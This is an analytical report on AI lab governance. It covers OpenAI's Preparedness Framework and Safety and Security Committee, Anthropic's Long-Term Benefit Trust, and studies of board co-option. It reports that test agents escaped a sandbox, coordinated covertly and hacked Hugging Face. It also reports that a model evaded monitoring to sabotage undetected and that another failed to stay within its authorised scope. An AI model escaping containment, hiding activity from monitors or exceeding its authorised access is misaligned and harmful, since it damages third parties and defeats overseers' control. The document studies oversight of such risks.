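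OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its procedure for launches. The first version, from December 2023 and summarised in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, created the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results for management. The current version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. In each area, a model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it creates a new kind of threat. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

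Suppose OpenAI has a new model that may be very good at hacking. Staff first run automated tests with threshold scores set in advance. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker might get around the refusals. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for slower and more expensive checks, such as having human experts try to misuse the model.

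If the model has reached the High level, it needs adequate safeguards before release. Staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend the release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited launch. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible. OpenAI's leadership makes management's final decision and may reject the group's advice.

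The Safety and Security Committee oversees that decision. After company leaders brief it on the safety evaluations, it can let the release go ahead, ask for more information, require further mitigations or halt the launch. The committee therefore gets its briefing from the people whose decision it is checking, and the advice they pass on comes from a group that OpenAI has asked to avoid disruption. If the committee relied on the briefing alone, it would be close to the uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model. It has some protection against this because Kolter can judge a technical report for himself and OpenAI has promised the committee regular contact with its safety and security teams.

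It is unclear how closely practice follows this sequence. OpenAI last revised the framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain complains that it omits the committee's negotiated power to stop a deployment. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at every stage from training to public release, and said the resulting determinations "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, relayed a TechCrunch report that the committee has the final say on whether a model is released. The two descriptions are compatible if the committee can stop any release but does not examine every safety decision beforehand. That division of labour would be sensible, provided that someone else reliably identifies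 the decisions the committee needs to see.

### Two formal requests for delay

In late 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. On 12 May 2026 he had to answer under oath in *Musk v. Altman*. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that many other times it had delayed a model by asking questions or wanting more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

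Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the veto works. The committee had held its power to delay releases for about twenty months when he testified, and if he is right, it used that power repeatedly. His mention of a final review also suggests that OpenAI held at least some launches until the committee finished, regardless of what the contract requires. He had a reason to present the committee as active, since OpenAI was defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. But he gave a specific number under oath, and the company's records could have contradicted it.

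The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. Executives may accept the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for delays they didn't much mind. A three-day delay to repeat a test would do OpenAI little harm, but holding back a finished model for three months while a rival launches its own could do a great deal. In his quoted testimony, Kolter doesn't identify the models or say how long the delays were. There is no known case of the committee wanting a long delay that Altman opposed.

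### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on models including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests to measure their hacking skill, according to the company's disclosure as quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

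Not For Private Gain's chronology, drawn largely from OpenAI's disclosures, begins two months earlier. From 12 May, agents that should have been isolated were exchanging messages on an improvised message board. Staff noticed some of this in May but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, employees responding to suspicious activity traced it to the cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July.

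IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that investigators at Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. Around 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials, copied private code, and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

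OpenAI's employees had two clear chances to prevent the attack, when they let the evaluation continue on 27 June and when they restarted testing on 7 July. Both decisions fell within the committee's remit, because the agreements cover the development of models as well as their release. But an internal test, unlike a launch, may have no scheduled point at which the committee can object. To stop this test, the committee would have needed someone to tell it about the warning signs, and an employee who thinks an evaluation can safely continue is unlikely to alert the board.

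It is not known whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee the investigation after the attack, which is the committee's only publicly confirmed role in the affair. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by early September, according to Сизов, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of them.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, did not run on these evaluations. Because the committee oversees safety processes, it could have asked which dangerous tests ran without monitoring, even if it did not know about the early warnings or the message board. Perhaps it did ask and received a wrong or reassuring answer. If it never asked, it was partly responsible for the failure.

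Not For Private Gain also suggests that the attack may show a breach of the duty to consider only the mission. The evidence for this is weaker, because the duty applies to directors and the known decisions came from staff, who may simply have misjudged the danger. Proving a breach would require showing that directors considered the matter and let financial interests influence them.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

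The decision to release GPT-6 Astra is closer to the committee's main purpose. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it on 3 September.

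Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company had also said it expected to update the framework before it had such a model. When the coalition Not For Private Gain published its report in September, OpenAI had promised an update but not delivered one. The coalition accuses the company of improvising protections when it needed them instead of following a standard it had already written.

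OpenAI can answer that it slowed down. It paused certain frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. In August it said many Astra workloads would stay paused until they met new security requirements, and it restarted its large training run only on 28 August. It also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. In tests modelled on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

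This may satisfy the framework, which calls for specified safeguards but does not clearly require OpenAI to publish them in the framework. But OpenAI wrote the standard and judged that it had met it within a few weeks, with a major product waiting. An independent committee is most useful in this situation because its members have no launch to protect and can ask whether the standard is high enough.

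The release also involved a trade-off on which reasonable directors could have disagreed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, reported that Astra respected safety restrictions better than its predecessor but was harder to monitor. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI relied on the better behaviour and added monitoring to every external use in which the model operates tools. A director more worried about hidden misbehaviour might have delayed the release, because good behaviour in tests is less reassuring if the model can hide what it is doing.

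Neither announcement mentions the committee. If the committee has the final say on releases, it must at least have declined to stop Astra, but no vote, condition or dissent is public. It may have demanded the restrictions on hacking or approved a plan that the executives had already settled.

Even less is known about who decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI wrote "we" throughout, which could mean the executives, the Safety Advisory Group or the committee.

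The committee might deserve some credit even if the executives acted first. People who expect a refusal often withdraw a proposal before anyone has to refuse it, so a strong veto may leave little evidence of its effect. But the executives had other reasons to wait. California was investigating the July attack, and another incident would have been very damaging. A delay in the autumn of 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the committee unless someone discloses who asked for it.

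### Too few people, on the wrong boards

Not For Private Gain's main structural criticism is that the committee is too small for its job. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence of staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company. The OpenAI Foundation had hired people to give away money and run its operations, but had no chief executive when the report appeared. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

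OpenAI may have unannounced staff working for the committee, since the support agreement is not public. But Taylor's answer suggests that the nonprofit doesn't think safety oversight needs many people of its own. The agreements also make the company responsible for supplying staff for that work. Employees on loan from the company would know its systems well, but they might hesitate to criticise managers they will return to. Staff hired by the nonprofit would be freer to speak but would take longer to find out what was happening inside the company.

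The committee also depends on the company's own safety teams. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements, claims that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack. This would show that management can reorganise the work on which the committee bases its judgments, though it would not prove that testing got worse, since another team can continue the tests.

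The critics also object to the near-total overlap between the two boards. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain points out that both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that D'Angelo, one of the committee's original members, holds a personal stake in Cerebras, which has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI.

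Directors who sit on both boards have the advantage of knowing what is happening in the company. The 2023 board suffered badly from not knowing. Their duties on the two boards should not conflict on safety and security issues, where directors of either board may consider only the mission. The duties can still conflict over whether an issue counts as safety and security at all. A director who wants to give weight to revenue can argue that a decision is purely commercial, and OpenAI has not published how it separates commercial decisions from safety and security ones.

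If the company's directors ignore the committee, the nonprofit's last resort is to remove them. The overlap also weakens this power, because most of the people who would have to vote for the removal would be voting to remove themselves.

The critics also worry that OpenAI is moving towards weaker rules. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its formal safety framework under California law. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework, because it largely leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally and makes outside input optional. When OpenAI published the document, it said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. The critics and OpenAI can both be right, because OpenAI still has the stricter rules, but California's penalties for breaking a company's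 framework apply to the looser ones. That leaves the committee as the main body able to enforce the requirements found only in the stricter rules.

### Changes since September 2026

On 9 September OpenAI added Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board and to the committee. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots, while at OpenAI, and later founded a research centre on AI alignment. The agreements required that within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026, a second director besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board, and his appointment met that requirement. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that OpenAI complied but calls the appointment the bare minimum, since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

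The change to the committee is larger than that ratio suggests. Christiano is its second technical expert, and he can attend company board meetings as a non-voting observer. In a statement quoted by Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. He added that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. He joined six days after Astra's release, so the decision to release it does not show how he will use his vote.

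OpenAI has also tried to make incidents like the July attack easier to catch. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a test in which the company replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring on. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. People still have to act on an alert. On 20 September OpenAI detected another escape within minutes, but according to a complaint filed by California, the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in.

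That complaint is part of a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed on 16 November against the company and the Foundation. California had helped to write the committee's powers, which the Foundation was supposed to exercise. The allegations remain unproven. OpenAI's spokesman said in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has made an extensive and transparent effort to address it. On the day of the filing, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

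The agreements require OpenAI to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026, but it is unclear whether OpenAI has published it. Not For Private Gain wants the report to disclose when the committee delayed models, what it knew before the Hugging Face attack, how many people work for it and how the contract defines safety and security. The agreements do not appear to require any of these details.

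## Choosing the board: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Paul Christiano was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before he joined OpenAI's safety committee. At OpenAI he can vote to stop a model, but Anthropic's trustees have no such vote, and executives can release a model without their permission. The trustees choose most of Anthropic's directors and can influence other decisions only through those directors.

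### From the trustees to the chief executive

The trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, use their Class T share to elect and remove four of the seven directors. Those four have enough votes to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, or order him to hold back a model.

A vote to dismiss Dario Amodei would be close. The other three directors are Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board; and Yasmin Razavi, of the investment firm Spark Capital. If those three oppose the dismissal, all four of the trust's directors must vote for it. All four are still needed if Amodei doesn't take part, because three votes out of six are not a majority. OpenAI's directors also had four votes for dismissal in 2023, and none to spare. Anthropic's trustees can replace a director who hesitates, which OpenAI's directors could not do. But Amodei would probably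 hear of the replacement, and the new director would have to judge the case within days.

None of the powers that Anthropic and its lawyers have described lets the trust itself delay a release. If the trustees came to believe that Anthropic would release a dangerous model next week, they could use their right to information to ask for the test results, and they could urge the four directors to call a board meeting. They couldn't give those directors orders, because a director owes her duties to the company and its stockholders, whoever elected her.

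In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it expected the trust to deal mainly with long-range issues. Its example was making sure the company's leaders have reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if that means not being first to market. A director who knows that the trustees can end her term may well ask harder questions about testing. But that influence has to build up long before a launch, and it depends on the trustees having chosen someone who knows what to ask.

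The trustees also receive advance notice of some decisions that could materially change the company. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, describes the company's charter, which the blogger had obtained from the state of Delaware. Anthropic had to give the trust five calendar days to intervene before selling or transferring stock with half or more of the total votes. The blogger would have preferred a threshold of 2%, since control can change hands in small steps. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic adopted in 2023, the board had to consult the trustees before changing the policy, but the board made the decision.

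### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Besides Christiano they were Jason Matheny, who led the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action and Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, two global health charities; and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors. They serve one-year terms, which Morley and colleagues, the trust's outside lawyers, present as a way for trustees to re-evaluate one another regularly. Such short terms make it equally easy to drop a trustee who does nothing or one who causes trouble.

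Before appointing anyone, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, though they don't have to follow them. This gives the chief executive, whom the trust may one day need to remove, a regular chance to comment on who will sit on the trust.

Reports differ on how many of the trust's five seats are filled. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and the AI Lab Watch blogger complained in a comment under *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* that the trust had replaced neither. Shah now chairs it. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court who was leading the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Anthropic has also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. According to Financial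 Express, the revised prospectus describes a trust "intended to have" five trustees, which suggests that some may be missing. The number matters because, if the trustees decide by simple majority, two people could control a trust of three, and with it most of Anthropic's board.

The blogger thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. The appointments mostly support his view. Christiano was the specialist in AI alignment among the original five trustees, while Cuéllar is known for his work in law and Bernanke for his in central banking. But the trustees' main job is to choose directors and judge their performance, and someone who has run a central bank may be better at that than someone who trains neural networks. If executives and the company's researchers disagree about whether a model is safe, though, the trustees will need technical help to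 know whom to believe. They could ask for it, because their agreement with Anthropic lets them request resources as well as information.

The trustees' legal purpose also limits how far they can favour caution. Unlike OpenAI's directors, they must consider profit even on questions of safety. A trustee could reasonably decide that avoiding a catastrophe outweighs a year's revenue, but she couldn't ignore the revenue.

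### From one seat to a majority

Anthropic's founders planned something like the trust from the start. The documents for the company's first large investment round, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Anthropic and its lawyers redesigned it in the meantime. In 2023 the company amended its charter to create the Class T stock and gave its newer investors their own board seat.

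The trust's power was to grow in stages, partly so that Anthropic could correct mistakes while the stakes were still low. The trustees could fill one seat on what was then a five-member board from autumn 2023, two from July 2024 and three from November 2024. Their first director, Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, did not join until May 2024. Their appointees became a majority in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, to a board that had grown to seven. This was about seventeen months after the trustees became entitled to a majority. Leaving seats unfilled is one way a veto body can fail to act, and during those months the trust's appointees could not have outvoted the other directors.

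The trust's other directors are Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Hastings is also the lead independent director, who usually speaks for the board members outside management.

Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. The trust chose both of them, which gives the committee some independence from Amodei. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has experience with products that can't be sold until a regulator allows it, though as the applicant. Neither man is an AI researcher, whereas two members of OpenAI's committee are.

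It is unclear whether this committee can veto a release. If it can, a disagreement between its two members would leave it without a majority. Either way, the full board can forbid a release, and the trust's directors have enough votes to do so.

### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion by selling about 980 million shares. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) called the offering the biggest ever.

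In an ordinary listing, the new stockholders would gradually gain control of the board. Amodei had little protection against this because he owned only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The seven co-founders together hold about 1.7 billion shares, some of them as options, or roughly 13% of the company. If every share had carried one vote, outsiders could easily have outvoted them.

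The founders' Class F share prevents that, because it carries 50.1% of the general vote however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues later. Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, the company that holds the share, so any four of the seven can decide how to use it. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, whom the prospectus describes as "often referred to as a co-founder", is not a member of Founder LLC.

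The founders' share carries no votes in elections for the trust's four board seats, but it lets the founders decide who fills the other three. Investors had a seat of their own before the listing, and now they can win one only with the founders' agreement. The listing therefore left the trust's majority intact and moved power from outside investors to the founders.

Thezvi's claim that the founders will "largely run Anthropic indefinitely" through Class F is a little too strong, because three directors out of seven can't run a company if the other four oppose them. The founders run Anthropic because they hold its top jobs and the trust's directors leave them there. His claim would be right if the founders could also get rid of the trust, and whether they can depends on the override.

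The trust is meant to check Anthropic's executives, but its power also exempts the company from a rule that would normally keep them off the board's nominating committee. Because the trust controls a majority of board seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and need not have an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its executives, on that committee. The harm may be small, since the trust and the founders each choose their own directors anyway.

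Once most of the founders have gone, Class F disappears and their power ends. The board then divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so stockholders can replace only about a third of it in any year. Companies have often used such terms to slow hostile takeovers. As long as the trust elects a majority, an outsider who wins all the other seats still can't control the board, so the staggered terms matter most if the trust has also lost its stock. If that stock ends up with someone who is not bound by the mission, the directors must still follow the company's public benefit provisions.

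### One controlling founder or seven

Other technology companies have gone public without giving up control, usually by giving one person extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds special shares that carry a majority of its votes. Elon Musk has similar control of SpaceX, whose listing in June 2026 concentrated power in him, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. No one can remove either man unless he votes for it or leaves his directors free to act against him. The controlling stockholder of such a company can also end a safety committee at any time.

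According to the same report, Meta pushed back for years against shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. They had little hope of winning a vote that Zuckerberg opposed, however good their case was. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue.

Anthropic's public shareholders can't win a contested vote either, but its chief executive is much less secure. Amodei has one of the seven votes within Founder LLC. Even with his sister's support, he needs two more founders for a majority, and the founders together don't choose most of the board. The rules therefore allow him to be removed against his will, but the seven founders left OpenAI together and have stayed united for more than five years, so they may well vote together.

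*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds The New York Times to the list of models. The Times's structure is the closest precedent for Class T. A family trust holds most of a special class of the company's stock, and that class elects about 70% of the directors. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, however, the family owns a valuable business and bears the financial results of its choices.

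### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic called the stockholders' power to override the trust a "failsafe". Under the 2024 charter, an override required 75% of the general votes until November 2025 and 85% after that. The count excluded the trust's own stock and shares without a general vote.

The charter could also be changed without an 85% vote of all stockholders. From November 2025, this second route required approval from holders of three-quarters of the founders' voting common stock, half of the preferred stock from the first investment round, and three-quarters of the other voting preferred stock. Preferred stock, which early investors usually get, carries rights that ordinary shares lack. Both routes also required approval from at least 75% of the board. On a board of seven, that means six directors, at least three of whom the trust must have elected. If this rule still applies,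 nobody can amend the charter to weaken the trust unless most of the directors it elected agree.

The 85% rule probably does not survive in this form. All five classes of stock in the prospectus are common stock, so at least the part of the rule that depends on votes by preferred stockholders must have been rewritten.

Some override survives if thezvi is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. This would be hard under the old 85% rule, because after so many share sales to outsiders, the founders and staff are unlikely to hold enough ordinary votes. His reading is more plausible if Anthropic has written a new rule that uses Class E, the employees' stock, which votes only on special matters. He says the number of Class E votes depends almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity, and that the class expires together with Class F.

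If that is how it works, the employees with the most say over the trust are those who have promised the most stock to charity. They have less to gain personally from a higher share price than OpenAI's staff had in 2023. But they may still want the price to rise for the charities' sake, and most of them work for the executives the trust is supposed to check.

If the 85% threshold survives, its effect depends heavily on whether the founders' Class F share counts towards it. Under the 2024 wording it would, because the rule covered all stock "entitled to vote generally" and excluded only the trust's stock and non-voting preferred shares. But the lawyers wrote that rule before Class F existed. Had it existed, they might have excluded it too, because a share that always carries 50.1% of the vote changes how much support a supermajority needs from other shareholders.

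Suppose that Class F counts. Everyone else together has 49.9% of the vote, so nobody can reach 85% without the founders. The founders, for their part, need another 34.9 points:

34.9 ÷ 49.9 ≈ 70%.

They must therefore win about 70% of the ordinary votes, some of which they already hold. If their ordinary shares are about 13% of the total, they bring roughly 6 points and need about 65% of the other stockholders' votes.

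If Class F doesn't count, an override needs 85% of the ordinary votes, so holders of just over 15% can save the trust. The founders may be able to do this by themselves. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offering price, which together makes at least 2.4 billion of roughly 13 billion shares. Both companies receive Class N stock, which has no general vote. If all their shares are Class N, the founders' share of the remaining votes rises from about 13% to nearly 16%. These figures are rounded and include some stock options, so the founders could also fall slightly short.

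| | Class F counts | Class F does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Can outside investors overrule the trust without the founders? | No | Only with 85% of ordinary votes, which the founders may be able to block |
| What do the founders need to overrule it? | About 70% of ordinary votes, including their own | 85% of ordinary votes, including their own |
| What do others need to save it from the founders? | Just over 30% of ordinary votes | Just over 15% of ordinary votes |

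Counting Class F therefore protects the trust from investors but makes it more vulnerable to the founders. If the trust stops a lucrative release that the founders also think is too dangerous, investors can't retaliate by abolishing it. If it dismisses Amodei and the other founders side with him, they already hold more than half of the votes.

The old threshold also applied to all outstanding votes, not just those cast, so not voting had the same effect as voting to keep the trust. Small investors often don't vote. Revell reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for them, but that is only about 1.5% of the company. Their absence from the vote would matter only if larger investors also didn't vote or voted no.

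### Is the trust powerless?

The best-known criticism of the trust came from the AI Lab Watch blogger, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic had told the public that stockholders could overrule the trustees, but not how many it would take. Amazon and Google might hold enough shares to do it. Even an unused override could make the trustees timid, since they would know they might lose their powers the first time they did something investors disliked. Since Anthropic could easily publish the trust agreement, the blogger also concluded that the company was probably withholding it because the details would look bad.

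Anthropic and its lawyers had explained the override before this criticism appeared. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said that such experiments rarely go right on the first try, so it needed a way to repair the trust if the trustees would not agree. Morley and colleagues added that the override protects stockholders from the trustees, and that the required majority grows as the technology becomes more powerful. This is a fair defence of having an override, leaving aside whether stockholders should hold it. But it doesn't answer the complaint about secrecy, because Anthropic could have created the same override and published the required majority.

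The threshold the blogger eventually found was better than the secrecy had suggested, and in a later comment the blogger tentatively called it "super reasonable". The fear about Amazon and Google also looks weaker now that their stock carries no general vote. The assumption that undisclosed terms were bad proved wrong when someone could check it, which is some reason to be less suspicious of the parts that remain hidden.

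But the most useful powers over the trust may lie in the trust agreement. Someone who wanted to weaken the trust could change how trustees are chosen, or what they must do before removing a director, without abolishing the trust's stock or amending the charter. Morley and colleagues write that the charter, the trust agreement and the related contracts all follow the same amendment process. They say stockholders can make amendments by a supermajority vote, but do not mention the board approval that protects the charter. If the trust agreement lacks that protection, it is easier to change than the charter.

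At first the blogger also worried that the company and long-standing stockholders could subvert the trust by using their right to enforce it. Someone with independent knowledge later told the blogger that this right is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the rules. But the rules require the trustees to take profit into account, so a stockholder could accuse a very cautious trust of breaking them. Even if the suit failed, it might take up much of the trustees' time while they were trying to replace the board.

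A commenter on the original criticism made a different objection, that few boards are very effective and outsiders should assume the worst until they see evidence otherwise. The trust has given them little such evidence. It has appointed directors, some of them late, but as far as outsiders know, it has never removed one or used its influence to stop something Amodei wanted. Anthropic could reply that good directors make such action unnecessary. That may be true, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the trustees had no need to act or were unwilling to.

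On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise is so general that stockholders could hardly enforce it, but the trust's directors could dismiss him for breaking it if the company's staff accepted the decision.

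The next few months would be a bad time for the trust's directors to test their power to dismiss Amodei. Most existing stockholders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days after the listing, and the founders for up to a year. The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. Much of the staff's wealth may therefore remain in shares they cannot sell until the middle of May 2027. If the directors dismissed Amodei before then, they would be asking employees to accept a decision that could lower the value of those shares. OpenAI's directors asked the same of their employees in November 2023, when a share sale was pending.

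## Capture, bypass and abolition

As far as outsiders know, Anthropic's trust has never removed a director, and OpenAI's safety committee has formally asked for only two delays. This record is consistent with a veto body that has had little to object to, but also with a captured one, meaning one that has come to serve the people it ought to restrain.

A captured body keeps its legal powers and still meets, but it votes as management would like. Outsiders can easily mistake three other situations for capture. In honest agreement, the members examine the evidence and conclude that management is right. In a bypass, executives act without the body, or before it knows enough to object, as Microsoft did when it tested GPT-4 in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. In abolition, the body is dissolved or loses its powers. The members of a bypassed or abolished body may have been independent,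 and that may be why it was bypassed or abolished.

The test for most of these cases is whether the body would have objected on the same evidence if its members owed management nothing. Members may receive fees or shares from management, but they may also be grateful for their appointment, hope for another term, or need continued access to the staff who answer their questions. Holding the evidence fixed distinguishes capture from bypass. If executives hide a bad test result and the committee approves the release, they have bypassed the committee even though it voted. If the committee saw the result and approved the release, but equally skilled outsiders would have asked for another month of testing, the committee is probably captured.

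Nobody can rerun a real vote with different members, so economists have compared directors who owe the chief executive more with directors who owe him less, at well over a thousand ordinary companies.

### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

A chief executive can capture a board most directly by helping to choose its directors. He can favour people likely to agree with him, and even a director with no such leaning may feel that she owes him something. *Co-opted Boards and Corporate Cash Holdings* (2023) attributes part of the effect of such appointments to reciprocity, the social norm of returning favours.

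Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, measured this as the share of directors who joined the board after the current chief executive took office, whom they called co-opted. In the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies, an average of 69% of directors from 1996 to 2010 were independent in the usual sense of having no job at the company or other close tie to it, but 47% were co-opted.

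Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company's shares do badly. This link weakened by almost two-thirds when co-option rose by one standard deviation, or about three extra co-opted directors on a board of ten. The chief executive's pay also rose by about 7%, or $345,000 a year, without becoming more closely tied to performance. Investment in plant and equipment rose by about 3%.

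The comparison closest to the test for capture is between independent directors who joined before the chief executive and those who joined after him, all of whom met the same legal definition of independence. Boards with more independent directors who joined before him were quicker to dismiss him for poor returns and paid him less, while boards with more who joined after him were slower to dismiss him for poor returns and paid him more. Coles and colleagues conclude that once a chief executive has co-opted a director, her formal independence makes no difference to how well she monitors him.

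This could still be a coincidence of timing, because a successful chief executive can stay for years, collect raises and see many directors come and go without capturing any of them. The study therefore controls for the chief executive's time in office and compares each company with itself in different years. It also uses a 2002 rule change, when the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short mostly added new directors. Because these directors arrived after the chief executive, a reform intended to make boards more independent also made them more co-opted. In this test, the results for dismissal and pay had the same sign as before but somewhat weaker statistical support, and the result for investment was no longer significant.

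The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. The experiment's estimate for pay implies that going from no co-opted directors to a full set would more than double the chief executive's pay, against an increase of about a fifth in the main analysis. The records also don't reliably show who was forced out, so the study treats every departure before the age of 60 as a dismissal. With returns held equal, such departures were more common under co-opted boards, which is odd if those boards protect their chief executives. This may be partly because co-option tends to rise every year a chief executive stays, so it is usually at its highest when he leaves.

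Later research mostly points the same way, though it is uneven. Hasan and Miah (2025), in *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, reviewed thirty articles, most of which reported harm to companies. One linked co-opted audit committees to more misstated accounts, though the link was weaker when the committee's chair had accounting expertise. Another, on Australian pension funds, found that only independent directors who were not co-opted were associated with better performance and lower fees. But only 17 of the thirty articles addressed whether co-option caused the outcomes, and 70% used American companies. The review is also careless in places. It includes an article about local elites in Sierra Leone, and it reports one study's finding on stock analysts' recommendations in two opposite ways.

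Studies disagree about whether co-opted boards adopt more defences against takeovers. The review cites a 2021 study that found they adopted fewer, whereas Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, found they adopted more. Co-option may also have benefits. *The bright side of co-opted boards* finds more innovation at companies with such boards and suggests that managers take useful risks when one failed project won't cost them their jobs.

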